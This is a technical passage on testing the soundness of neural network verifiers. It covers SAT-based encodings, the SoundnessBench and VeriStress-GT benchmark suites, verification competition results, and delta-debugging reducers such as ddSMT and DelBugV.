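Each formula becomes a fully connected network with one hidden layer and one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. With v variables and c clauses, the network has c + 2v hidden ReLUs and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. The bad region is y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The first condition requires every clause to be true, and the second requires every input to be exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample is therefore an assignment that satisfies the formula, and the verifier should answer SAT exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

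The published description gives the layer sizes and output conditions but not the weights. The weights below are one choice that fits it, for a formula with the single clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". One hidden ReLU checks the clause:

h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)) = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂)

y₁ = 1 − h

When the inputs are 0 or 1, h is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more ReLUs for each variable measure how far it is from 0 or 1:

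bᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

y₂ = b₁ + b₂ + b₃

Each bᵢ is 0 at both ends of the range and rises to 0.5 in the middle.

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | y₁ | y₂ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes, the clause is true |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | No, the clause is false |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | No, the inputs are not binary |

With more clauses, the network subtracts one such h for each clause, so y₁ reaches 1 only if all of them are true.

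The last row shows why the condition on y₂ is necessary. If every variable is 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, which is enough to make h zero. Without the condition on y₂, this input would be a counterexample for every formula, including the unsatisfiable ones.

This encoding tests a verifier's case splitting. For each variable xᵢ, the ReLU with input 2xᵢ − 1 can be active or inactive, and only certain combinations satisfy the formula. If a satisfiable formula has few solutions and the verifier skips the case that contains them, it will wrongly return UNSAT.

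The encoding also tests how a verifier handles boundaries, because y₁ cannot exceed 1, y₂ cannot fall below 0, and every counterexample lies exactly on both limits. For the weights above, linear bound propagation gives a lower bound on y₂ of exactly 0. A verifier that incorrectly implements "at most 0" as "less than 0" would treat this bound as proof that no counterexample exists and return UNSAT for a satisfiable formula.

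Rounding is much less of a problem for the unsatisfiable formulas. If the inputs are all 0 or 1, at least one clause is false and y₁ is at most 0, far from the required 1. Moving the inputs by a ten-thousandth barely changes y₁, so rounding error can't explain an invalid counterexample.

### Training a network to hide a counterexample

Zhou and colleagues created SoundnessBench by training networks to give a wrong answer at a chosen input and right answers almost everywhere around it. A tester can confirm that this input is a counterexample by running the network on it once. The verifier isn't given the input, and its attack will probably miss it, so it has to attempt a proof. If it then returns UNSAT, that result is false.

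The networks classify small arrays of random numbers into two classes. For each network, the team drew 20 random inputs with random labels and surrounded each with a region in which every number could change by up to ε (0.2 or 0.5). They planted a counterexample near a corner of ten of these regions by moving every number in the input up or down by 98% to 100% of ε. The other ten regions had no planted counterexample, so a developer couldn't assume that every property was false.

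Training minimises the sum of two losses. For each planted point, one loss is

max(0, correct label's score − wrong label's score + 0.01)

If the correct label scores 2 and the wrong one 1.5, the loss is 0.51. The loss falls to zero once the wrong label leads by 0.01, so training stops pushing the scores further apart. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, would keep increasing the lead. Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead made the planted points easier for attacks to find.

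The other loss comes from adversarial training, in which an attack searches each region for inputs that the network gets wrong, and the network is then trained to get them right. The two losses conflict because adversarial training works to remove the kind of mistake that the team wants to keep. Correcting the network on one new input also tended to break its answers on inputs it had already learned. The team therefore kept the attack's last 300 results for each region, one from each round of training, and trained on all of them together.

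Both techniques were needed to keep most of the counterexamples hidden. Zhou and colleagues trained four versions of a small convolutional network five times each. The average number of the ten planted counterexamples that stayed hidden was at most 1.2 without the limit on the lead and between 5.8 and 10 with it. When the window held only one or ten results, no counterexample stayed hidden in any run.

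The finished suite has 26 networks, including fully connected and convolutional networks and vision transformers. The networks misclassified all 260 of their planted points. The team then attacked every region again, running 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and also using AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They discarded the planted counterexample in any region where an attack succeeded, which left 206. Twenty-two networks still had at least seven each, but one had none.

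### The false proofs

Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou on the suite, with a limit of 100 seconds per query. The table lists every network on which a verifier reported a false property as proved. "Neurons" and "inputs" indicate what the verifier splits.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
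|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| Pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 6 (67%) | 9 (100%) | 3 (33%) | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (100%) |
| Transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 (90%) |
| Transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (100%) |

The percentages can mislead without the counts. The four figures of 100% in the top row all come from one query, so that row adds little to the row below. Zhou and colleagues also report a rate of 0% for every verifier on another pooling network, but that network had no hidden counterexamples left, so the 0% rates don't reflect any test.

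Across all 206 false properties, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs when splitting on neurons, all because of the pooling bug in their shared library. Marabou 2023 gave 29. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 gave none, though neither supports the transformers.

The pooling bug did not always produce wrong results. Another pooling network had ten hidden counterexamples, and neither α,β-CROWN nor NeuralSAT reported any of its false properties as proved. With 75 inputs and the larger ε, the bounds were probably too loose for the verifiers to complete even an incorrect proof. If this had been the only pooling network in the suite, the tests would not have exposed the bug.

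The bugs that Zhou and colleagues planted in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT give a better idea of how large an error the suite can miss. The smallest shrinkage of the bounds that caused a false proof was 26%, so a verifier whose bounds are 10% too narrow could pass every test. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, NeuralSAT gave its first false proof at a shrinkage of 27% and proved all nine false properties at 33%, while α,β-CROWN gave its first at 28% but did not prove all nine until 62%.

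Better attacks may also find the hidden counterexamples, and some verifiers already find a few. When splitting on inputs, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for four of the 11 false properties on the two networks with sigmoid activations. The average across the two networks is 65%, because it again gives a network with one query the same weight as a network with ten. Zhou and colleagues suggest retraining the networks against any stronger attack that appears, which requires changing only the attack used in training.

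### Could rounding explain the false proofs?

The hidden counterexamples lie very close to inputs that the network classifies correctly. Zhou and colleagues used an attack to estimate the distance from each counterexample to the nearest such input, measured as the largest change to any one number in the input. The average distance was 0.00026 for the pooling network with nine counterexamples and 0.00073 for the transformer with 75 inputs.

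These distances help explain why attacks fail. In the pooling network, each of the 25 inputs can vary over a range of 1. A cube reaching 0.00026 in every direction from the counterexample would fill about 10⁻⁸² of that region. The actual set of counterexamples may extend further in some directions, but random sampling would still almost never hit it.

The counterexample is only 0.00026 from the boundary, but that is far enough that rounding is unlikely to explain why a verifier would miss it. Single-precision numbers near 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the distance covers a few thousand representable values. It is also more than 100 times the largest distance at which Murray found false certificates for ordinary single-precision networks. Training aimed for a lead of 0.01 in the output, which is far more than rounding should change in networks this small.

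The pattern of errors also suggests that rounding was not the cause. The false proofs occurred only with pooling, tanh and transformers, and the developers traced the pooling errors to a wrong formula. No verifier gave a false proof on the suite's plain ReLU networks, which were trained the same way. On one group of those networks, NeuralSAT proved 85% of the properties that had no planted counterexample. If closeness to the boundary were enough to cause false proofs, some should have appeared on the ReLU networks too.

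The published distances are averages for two networks, so individual counterexamples could be much closer to the boundary. Before reporting a bug based on a single false proof, a tester should check how much higher the wrong label scores than the correct one at the planted point and, if the difference is tiny, repeat the calculation with more digits.

### Properties that are true by construction

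SoundnessBench supplies false properties, while VeriStress-GT, a framework that Troxell and colleagues released in 2026, mainly supplies true ones. It has nine recipes, each of which produces a network and a reason why the network's classification can't change anywhere in the input region. Each recipe has settings that make the query harder without changing the answer.

One recipe makes the network constant over the whole region. For an input x that can range from α to β, it starts with

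t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β)

Both ReLUs are zero whenever x lies between α and β, so the result is t. The recipe does this for every input and passes the results to another network, which can be as large and complicated as the tester likes. That network receives the same values throughout the region, so running it once gives its output for the entire region.

The small network from earlier can serve as the second part. Suppose the new first layer always turns x₁ into 0.5 and x₂ into −0.5 when both start in [−1, 1]. The output y₁ is then 3 for every allowed input, so the requirement that y₁ stay at or below 5, which was false for the original network, is now true. A verifier that returns SAT must have made a mistake.

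These queries are easy if the verifier supports the network. Both ReLUs in the formula are inactive over the whole region, so even interval arithmetic gives the exact answer. Four of the five verifiers that Troxell and colleagues tested proved all five of these queries, in an average of under six seconds. The queries are a reasonable test of the importer, but they barely test the code for splitting.

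A recipe for convolutional networks creates more difficulty by using pairs of neurons with the same weights and different biases. Let s be the weighted sum that both neurons receive, and let b be larger than c. Since ReLU never falls as its input rises,

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) ≥ 0

for every s. The correct class gets a score of Γ, a positive constant, plus the average of many such differences. Every other class gets 0. The correct class therefore always wins by at least Γ, on any input whatsoever.

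For one pair with b = 1, c = −1, Γ = 0.1 and s between −2 and 2, the lowest possible score is 0.1. Interval arithmetic treats the two neurons separately, putting ReLU(s + 1) between 0 and 3 and ReLU(s − 1) between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the score is −0.9. Linear bounds use the fact that both neurons depend on s, but even with the best slope the lower bound is only −0.15. The verifier has to split at least one of the neurons to prove a property that a person can prove in one line. On 46 queries of this kind, each of the five verifiers proved between 31 and 36.

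Another recipe uses pairs of neurons whose inputs always add up to a positive constant 2γ, so at least one input in each pair is γ or more. A verifier that bounds the neurons separately allows for the impossible case in which both are inactive. PyRAT proved all 14 of these queries, while α,β-CROWN proved 13, NeuralSAT 6 and Marabou 2.

### Just inside and just outside the exact limit

VeriStress-GT also includes queries that are true by a very small margin. For an ordinary ReLU network, Troxell and colleagues use MILP to calculate the exact robustness radius, the size of the smallest input change that lets another class score as high as the correct one. The property holds for any ε below that radius and fails for any ε above it.

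The small network is a simple example. If both inputs range from −ε to ε, y₁ reaches its largest value, 6ε, at (ε, −ε). The exact radius for the requirement that y₁ stay below 3 is therefore 0.5. At 0.999 times that radius, y₁ reaches only 2.997, so the right answer is UNSAT. At 1.001 times the radius, y₁ reaches 3.003, so the right answer is SAT.

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 queries from all nine recipes, with a limit of ten minutes each. They built every query so that the right answer would be UNSAT.

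| Verifier | UNSAT | False SAT | Timeout or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

The team attributes many of the eight false SATs to numerical tolerances. For example, several verifiers reported a violation when ε was set to 0.999 of the exact radius. A tool can easily make this mistake if it accepts constraints that are only nearly satisfied. In the example above, a tolerance of 0.005 would be enough for a tool to count 2.997 as a violation.

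These 225 queries can't expose a false UNSAT, because UNSAT is the right answer to all of them. Troxell and colleagues found their most serious bug, the faulty "or", in a separate test that set ε slightly larger than the exact radius, which made the properties false. The verifier still reported some of them as proved.

The exact-radius recipe works well for this purpose because it gives false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find. The constant network would be useless here because, if its output breaks the requirement, every allowed input is a counterexample and any attack will find one immediately.

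### How certain are the known answers?

Troxell and colleagues describe all 225 labels as having analytic proofs, but 53 of them depend on something weaker.

Thirty-one of the problems come from the exact-radius recipe, so their labels depend on a MILP solver. Rounding made such solvers fail on Zombori and colleagues' networks with huge weights. A large error is unlikely here because the networks are ordinary and small, with at most 100 neurons in each of two hidden layers. But some queries set ε to 0.9999 of the calculated radius. If the solver overestimates the radius by slightly more than one part in 10,000, the property is false and the label is wrong. A verifier that answers SAT on such a query may be right, so its answer perhaps shouldn't count as a bug until someone checks its counterexample.

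The labels for the false properties are more reliable. When the solver reports that another class's score matches the original class's at some distance, it also returns the input where this happens, and the tester can run the network on that input to check. The tester has to trust the solver only for the claim that no closer input exists. The faulty "or" can therefore be discovered even if the solver is wrong about the exact radius.

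The other 22 uncertain labels belong to networks that use powers such as x¹⁰ in place of ReLUs. To check that the decision boundary does not enter the region, the team ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points and kept the query if the search found no crossing. Such a search can miss a crossing that exists. Searches from 1,000 starting points missed every counterexample in Zhou and colleagues' suite, although those networks, unlike the polynomial ones, were trained to hide counterexamples from such searches.

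The remaining 172 labels follow from short mathematical proofs, but those proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Some of the queries have margins as small as 0.00001, so rounding could affect whether their labels hold when the network runs on a computer.

### Which bugs can each suite catch?

| | SAT ReLU | SoundnessBench | VeriStress-GT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries whose answer should be SAT | 50 | 206 | None among the 225, but the exact-radius recipe can make them |
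| Queries whose answer should be UNSAT | 50 | None known for certain | 225 |
| Source of the known answer | The Boolean formula | One run of the network | A proof, a solver or a numerical search |
| Types of network | One hidden layer of ReLUs | Fully connected, convolutional, average pooling, tanh, sigmoid, transformer | Fully connected, convolutional, attention, polynomial |
| Most alternatives joined by "or" in the bad region | 1 | 1 | 49 |

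False properties are more valuable tests because only they can expose a false UNSAT. True properties are still useful for checking tools that report violations without counterexamples, and for measuring how much a verifier can prove.

No single suite could have found all the known bugs. SoundnessBench could not have exposed the faulty "or", because its networks have only two classes, so the label can be wrong in only one way. SAT ReLU could not have exposed it either, because it joins its two output conditions with "and". The exact-radius networks have five classes, so the bad region has four alternatives, enough for the last one to hide the others. Neither SAT ReLU nor VeriStress-GT has a recipe with overlapping pooling windows, so both would have missed the bug in auto_LiRPA.

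Many common operations have no test of this kind. None of the three suites includes max pooling or the sines and cosines in the competition's power-grid networks. Troxell and colleagues list residual networks among the types they would like to add.

### Results in the competition

The competition's regular track included SAT ReLU and a version of SoundnessBench in 2025 and 2026. In 2025, α,β-CROWN had no incorrect results on either benchmark, and NeuralSAT had at most five on the two combined under the rule with no tolerance. In 2026, the tools other than Agate had 15 incorrect results on SAT ReLU, 14 of them from SuperSimple, and nine on SoundnessBench. One of those nine came from α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed SoundnessBench.

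SuperSimple's errors could be false proofs caused by the exact limits in SAT ReLU, or they could be invalid counterexamples.

The SoundnessBench results are even harder to interpret, because the organisers applied their usual rule instead of scoring the tools against the known answers. Every property in the 2025 version was false, according to Kaulen and colleagues' report. A tool that claimed to prove them all would still have received ten points for each one whose counterexample no competitor found. The designers had worked to make those counterexamples hard to find, so the scoring rule was least reliable on the benchmark meant to test soundness. Any false proofs among the nine incorrect results in 2026 are therefore only those that another tool happened to expose.

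The competition version also tests fewer operations than the original. It uses fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLUs, and it added a residual network in 2026. It has no pooling, tanh or attention, so it would not detect the pooling bug if that bug returned.

Announcing that every property was false also meant that a developer could have avoided the penalties without fixing any bugs, by programming a tool never to answer UNSAT on that benchmark. The 2026 description says only that some of the properties have hidden counterexamples.

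Scoring SoundnessBench against its known answers would take very little work. If the designers gave the organisers the planted counterexamples, the organisers could apply the existing rule as if a tool had found them, and every false UNSAT on those queries would receive the penalty.

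## How is a failing query shrunk until it can be debugged?

When verifiers disagree, or a test problem with a known answer exposes an error, the developer has a query on which a verifier is wrong, but it may be too large to study. Even an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and the bug may depend on only a handful of them. Delta debugging automatically searches for a smaller query that still makes the verifier fail.

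### Removing what the bug doesn't need

In delta debugging, a program repeatedly removes part of the failing input and reruns the faulty tool. If the tool still fails, the program keeps the smaller input. If not, it puts the part back and tries removing something else.

The faulty "or" from earlier makes a good example. Suppose the bad region has nine alternatives, only the third is reachable, and the verifier returns the result for whichever alternative comes last. The reducer could go through these steps:

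| Alternatives left | Verifier's answer | Right answer | What the reducer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Puts 1 to 4 back |
| 1 to 4 | UNSAT | SAT | Keeps the smaller query |
| 3 and 4 | UNSAT | SAT | Keeps the smaller query |
| 4 | UNSAT | UNSAT | Puts 3 back |
| 3 | SAT | SAT | Puts 4 back |

The result is a reachable alternative followed by an unreachable one, which almost spells out the bug.

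The standard reduction algorithm, ddmin, guarantees a 1-minimal result, meaning that removing any single remaining element makes the failure disappear. It doesn't guarantee the smallest possible failing input, which Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note is usually infeasible to find, in *Validity-Preserving Delta Debugging via Generator Trace Reduction*. They also explain that reduction is especially important for randomly generated tests, which can be long and tedious to read. Csmith, a generator of random C programs, found bugs most effectively when its programs averaged 81 kilobytes.

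Blindly removing parts of an input often makes it invalid. In an example from Ren and colleagues, a web form requires the user to type a password twice, and it fails whenever a valid password contains the letter c. The failing input is "abc" followed by "abc". Deleting any one stretch of text leaves two passwords that don't match, so the form rejects them before reaching the bug. Their tool, GReduce, instead shortens the run of the program that generated the input. Skipping the steps that added a and b gives "c" followed by "c", which is valid and still fails.

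Neural networks have the same difficulty. Deleting a neuron removes a row from one weight matrix, and the file is invalid unless the matching column is also removed from the next.

### Reducers for SAT and SMT solvers

Developers of logic solvers have used delta debugging for well over a decade. The Institute for Formal Models and Verification's *Fuzzing and Delta-Debugging Tools* lists reducers for SAT, SMT and quantified Boolean formula solvers. Niemetz and Biere (2013) argue in *ddSMT* that reduction is effective for SMT solvers when the formula is too large for other debugging techniques.

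*ddSMT 2.0* (Kremer, Niemetz and Preiner, 2021) describes the successor to ddSMT. The new tool has 48 kinds of simplification, from deleting whole commands to replacing the number 1234 with 0, and two strategies for applying them. One, based on ddmin, tries a simplification in many places at once. The other works through the formula's structure from the largest expressions to the smallest. The first is usually faster and the second often gives smaller results, so the tool can run them one after the other. Kremer and colleagues tested it on 244 failing inputs, many from bug reports for solvers such as Z3 and CVC4.

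A reducer also has to check that the smaller query still triggers the same failure. For a crash, ddSMT 2.0 compares the solver's exit code and printed output with the original ones. For a wrong answer, the user can supply a script that also runs a second solver. Incorrect models are the SMT equivalent of invalid counterexamples. Kremer and colleagues leave it to the solvers or other programs to check for them, because this is too complex to build into a reducer. Counterexamples for neural networks are much easier to check, since running the network once is enough.

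### DelBugV's main loop

DelBugV, which Elsaleh and Katz presented in 2023, applies delta debugging to neural network verifiers. It takes a faulty verifier, an oracle verifier and a query on which they disagree. It changes the network but not the property, because Elsaleh and Katz consider most properties simple already, while the size of the network greatly affects how long verification takes.

In each round, DelBugV makes a list of possible simplifications and tries them in order. After each one it runs the verifiers on the new query and keeps the simplified network if any of these conditions holds:

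1. The faulty verifier answers SAT, but its counterexample lies outside the input region.
2. The faulty verifier answers SAT, but the network's output on its counterexample lies outside the bad region.
3. Both verifiers give a definite answer, and the answers differ.

DelBugV rejects a change that doesn't work and tries the next one on the list. After a change works, it makes a new list for the smaller network. It stops when nothing on the list works or time runs out.

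The first two conditions don't involve the oracle, so if the original failure was an invalid counterexample, DelBugV can drop the third and use only the faulty verifier. Elsaleh and Katz call this single-verifier mode. This mode can't handle a false UNSAT, which comes with no counterexample.

### Fixing ReLUs and merging layers

DelBugV bases all its simplifications on one input, the counterexample that either the faulty verifier or the oracle returned. Each simplification is meant to preserve the network's output on that input, but it may change the outputs on other inputs.

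The most powerful simplification removes a whole layer of ReLUs. DelBugV checks which ReLUs in the layer are active on the counterexample, then replaces each active ReLU with its input and each inactive one with zero. The layer is then linear, so DelBugV can merge it with the next layer.

Let W₁ and b₁ be the weights and biases of the layer with the ReLUs, and W₂ and b₂ those of the next layer. Let D be a square matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each active neuron and zeros everywhere else. The merged layer has

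W = W₂DW₁ and b = W₂Db₁ + b₂

and it keeps the activation function of the second layer, if there is one.

Elsaleh and Katz give an example with one input, two hidden layers of three ReLUs each, and one output:

a₁ = ReLU(−5x + 10), a₂ = ReLU(−0.5x − 2.5), a₃ = ReLU(−x + 7)

c₁ = ReLU(0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃ + 8), c₂ = ReLU(0.5a₂ + 2), c₃ = ReLU(2a₁ + 0.5a₂ − a₃)

y = 0.25c₁ + 2c₂ + 0.5c₃

The input x ranges from 5 to 10, and the counterexample is x = 5. For this input, the first hidden layer outputs (0, 0, 2). The second layer's values before the ReLUs are (4, 2, −2), so c₁ and c₂ are active, c₃ is inactive, and y = 0.25 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 5.

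DelBugV replaces c₁ and c₂ with their inputs and c₃ with zero. Substituting these into the formula for y gives

y = 0.25(0.8a₁ − a₂ − 2a₃ + 8) + 2(0.5a₂ + 2) = 0.2a₁ + 0.75a₂ − 0.5a₃ + 6

The new output layer has weights (0.2, 0.75, −0.5) and bias 6. At x = 5 the network still outputs −0.5 × 2 + 6 = 5. This single step removed three of the network's eight neurons.

The same step works on the first hidden layer. Only a₃ is active at x = 5, so the network becomes

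y = −0.5(−x + 7) + 6 = 0.5x + 2.5

This is a straight line, and it still passes through y = 5 at x = 5.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions. This is a linear operation, so DelBugV can write the layer as an ordinary weight matrix. For example, a filter with weights (p, q) that moves one step at a time along four values gives three outputs, and the layer's matrix has the rows (p, q, 0, 0), (0, p, q, 0) and (0, 0, p, q).

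In general, an image of height h gives an output of height

⌊(h + 2m − k)/s⌋ + 1

where k is the height of the filter, s is the stride, m is the padding added at each edge, and the brackets mean rounding down. The width works the same way. The bias of each filter appears once for every position. After the conversion, DelBugV fixes the ReLUs and merges the layer with the next one, using the formulas above. If the next layer is also convolutional, DelBugV converts it first.

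The conversion doesn't change the number of neurons, but it can greatly increase the number of weights, so the network may grow before it shrinks. In the one convolutional network that Elsaleh and Katz tested, the first layer turns 3,072 values into 4,096, so its full matrix has about 12.6 million entries, nearly all of them zero.

### Merging neurons

DelBugV can also shrink a layer without removing it, by merging two neurons into one. If only one of them is active on the counterexample, DelBugV deletes the inactive one, which contributes nothing on that input.

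If both are active or both inactive, the new neuron's incoming weights and bias are the averages of the old ones. On the counterexample, its value before the ReLU is therefore the average of the old values, v₁ and v₂. If the old outgoing weights to some neuron in the next layer were o₁ and o₂, the new one is

o = 2(o₁v₁ + o₂v₂)/(v₁ + v₂)

Multiplying o by the average value gives o₁v₁ + o₂v₂, which is what the two active neurons contributed before. If both neurons are inactive, the merged one is inactive too, so its outgoing weight makes no difference on this input. (The general formula in the paper takes v₁ and v₂ from the following layer. This must be a misprint, because the paper's own example takes them from the layer that contains the two neurons.)

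In the example network, merging c₁ and c₂ gives a neuron that computes ReLU(0.4a₁ − 0.25a₂ − a₃ + 5). Its outgoing weight is 2(0.25 × 4 + 2 × 2)/(4 + 2) = 5/3. At x = 5 the neuron's value is 3, so it contributes 5 to the output, as c₁ and c₂ did together.

The outputs match on the counterexample but can drift apart elsewhere:

| Input | Original network | Last two layers merged | All layers merged | Only c₁ and c₂ merged |
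|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 10 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.33 |
| x = 0 (outside the input region) | 11 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 9.83 |

A simplification can change the correct answer to the query. Suppose the bad region is y ≥ 7. The original network's output never exceeds 6 for x between 5 and 10, so the answer is UNSAT. After both layer merges, the answer is SAT because x = 10 gives 7.5. The simplified query can still be used for debugging. If the verifier wrongly returned x = 5 as a counterexample to the original query and returns it again for the simplified one, the counterexample is still invalid because the output at x = 5 is still 5.

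### Which simplification to try first

Each simplification attempt requires running at least one verifier, and often two, so trying the simplifications in a good order saves a lot of time. DelBugV tries the convolutional layers first, then the fully connected layers from the output backwards, and only then merges individual neurons. A successful layer merge in an ACAS Xu network removes 50 neurons at once, whereas a neuron merge removes one.

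Elsaleh and Katz compared five ways of choosing which neurons to merge, on five ACAS Xu-sized queries with no layer merging:

| Which pairs DelBugV tried first | Successful merges | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary order | 37.2% | 96.0% |
| Most similar values | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Inactive pairs | 71.6% | 96.0% |
| Active pairs | 62.9% | 95.8% |
| Inactive pairs, then active pairs | 75.9% | 96.0% |

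The order in which merges were tried had almost no effect on the final size, but it greatly changed the number of attempts needed. Reducing six layers of 50 neurons to one neuron each takes 294 successful merges, which would require about 790 attempts in arbitrary order and about 390 in the best order.

The DelBugV paper compared merging layers forwards from the input with merging them backwards from the output on seven queries. The direction made no difference on four of them. On a fifth, both directions reached the same size, but working backwards took two attempts instead of three. On a sixth, working backwards removed six layers in nine attempts, while working forwards removed five in twelve. On the convolutional network, working forwards removed 65.8% of the neurons and working backwards removed none, so DelBugV now starts with the convolutional layers.

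### Thirteen disagreements from 2021

The main experiment used 13 queries on which two verifiers had disagreed in the 2021 competition. The verifiers involved were the competition versions of Marabou, NNV, nnenum and NeuralVerification.jl (called NV.jl in the competition). Eleven queries used ACAS Xu networks, one used an MNIST digit classifier, and one used a convolutional image classifier from the Oval21 benchmark. The layer counts in the table include the input and output layers.

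| Queries | Neurons before | Neurons after | Layers before | Layers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 5 queries | 310 | 6 or 7 | 8 | 2 |
| ACAS Xu, 1 query | 310 | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| ACAS Xu, 3 queries | 310 | 9 or 10 | 8 | 4 |
| ACAS Xu, 1 query | 310 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu, 1 query | 310 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| MNIST | 1,306 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Oval21 | 9,326 | 12 | 5 | 3 |

Elsaleh and Katz report an average reduction of 96.8%. Fixing ReLUs in fully connected layers accounted for 66% of that reduction on average, and the other two simplifications accounted for the remaining 34%.

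Some of these sizes are impossible under the paper's definition, which counts every neuron, including the inputs. The digit classifier has 784 inputs and ten outputs, and none of the three simplifications removes an input, so it can't have shrunk to 11 neurons. Twelve of the 13 final sizes make sense if the input layer counts as a single neuron after the reduction, although the starting sizes count every input. If all the inputs were counted both times, the reduction would be 39% for the digit classifier and about 89% on average.

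The number of hidden neurons is a fairer measure of how much DelBugV shrank the networks. It cut the digit classifier from 512 hidden neurons to none. It apparently cut the Oval21 network from 6,244 to one, and no ACAS Xu network seems to have kept more than seven of its 300.

The set of queries is narrow, though, and includes none from the pooling networks on which all of Marabou's mismatches occurred that year. The results also don't show which verifier was wrong in each case, or whether the error was a false UNSAT or an invalid counterexample.

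### When no ReLUs are left

Six of the 13 queries were shrunk to networks with only an input and an output layer. These networks are purely linear, so a verifier that still fails on one is failing at a much easier problem than neural network verification.

If a failing query has no ReLUs, the failure doesn't depend on ReLU relaxation, neuron phases or neuron splitting. The developer can concentrate on the code that reads the property, imports the network, bounds a linear layer, calls the linear solver or writes the counterexample.

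The right answer is also easy to work out without the verifier, because the sign of each weight determines which end of that input's range makes an output largest. In the example, y = 0.5x + 2.5 ranges from 5 to 7.5, so a verifier that claims y never exceeds 7 is wrong. A linear ACAS Xu network has 25 weights and five biases, few enough to check on paper. The digit classifier still has 7,840 weights, but a few lines of code can do the same calculation.

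Differences in tolerance between verifiers could also explain why nearly half the queries lost all their ReLUs. Each simplification preserves the output on the counterexample, so a counterexample that barely violates the property still barely violates it after every step. If two verifiers disagreed about the original query only because they used different tolerances, they may disagree about the linear network for the same reason. A developer can check this by evaluating the small network on the counterexample in exact fractions and measuring how far the output is from the limit.

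Queries that kept some ReLUs can also help with debugging. One ACAS Xu network kept all eight layers, apparently with one neuron in each hidden layer. In the comparison of directions, no attempt to remove a layer from one query of the same size succeeded, and this may well be the same query. The verifier's failure on it seems to depend on the ReLUs. Six ReLUs allow only 64 combinations of active and inactive states, so the developer can solve each case separately and see which one the verifier gets wrong.

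Rejected steps can also help. If fixing a particular layer makes the failure disappear, the developer can compare what the verifier does on two nearly identical queries, only one of which fails.

### Swapped roles

DelBugV's third condition requires the two verifiers to disagree, regardless of which is right. Elsaleh and Katz point out that after some simplification, the faulty verifier could therefore give the right answer and the oracle a wrong one, and DelBugV would go on shrinking a query that shows a bug in the oracle. They think this is unlikely because each step changes the network only locally. They suggest using several oracles that must all agree, which would make this error less likely but still possible.

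A simpler check would catch every swap, except in cases that depend on rounding. By the time DelBugV reaches the third condition, it has already confirmed that any counterexample from the faulty verifier is valid. So if the faulty verifier answered SAT and the oracle answered UNSAT, the oracle must be wrong, and DelBugV should reject the step. If the answers are reversed, DelBugV can run the network on the oracle's counterexample and keep the step only if the counterexample is valid.

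Elsaleh and Katz's formulas suggest that a false UNSAT needs an oracle only at the start, although they also say that it always needs one. The simplifications don't change the property or the output on the counterexample, so a valid counterexample to the original network is also valid for every simplified one, again apart from rounding. DelBugV could keep the original counterexample and just check that the faulty verifier still returns UNSAT. That counterexample could come from an attack or a suite such as SoundnessBench, with no second verifier. Elsaleh and Katz list reducing the need for oracles as future work.

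### Other ways to get stuck or misled

The small query may trigger a different bug from the one the original query triggered. DelBugV accepts any disagreement and any invalid counterexample, so a search that began with a false UNSAT could end with a counterexample slightly outside the input region. A stricter test could require the same kind of failure, but two bugs can produce the same kind of failure. After fixing the bug that the small query triggers, the developer should therefore run the original query again to check for another bug.

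Timeouts can also prevent shrinking. DelBugV rejects a step if either verifier times out or stops with an error, unless the faulty verifier has returned an invalid counterexample. This matters most at the beginning, when the network is still large. On the hardest queries the oracle may never finish, and then DelBugV can't make even its first step. Keeping the original counterexample would remove the oracle's timeouts but not the faulty verifier's.

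The simplifications work only on some types of network. They require piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU, so they wouldn't have worked on the tanh neurons in the networks on which Marabou gave false proofs. A reducer for auto_LiRPA's pooling bug would need different steps, such as shortening the input while keeping the kernel size and stride unequal. Rewriting the pooling layer as a weight matrix, as DelBugV does with convolutions, would bypass the faulty code and hide the bug.

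DelBugV also never shrinks the property. For the faulty "or", the list of alternatives matters far more than the network. DelBugV could cut the network down to a few neurons and still leave the developer with all the alternatives, when two would be enough.

### From a small query to a fix

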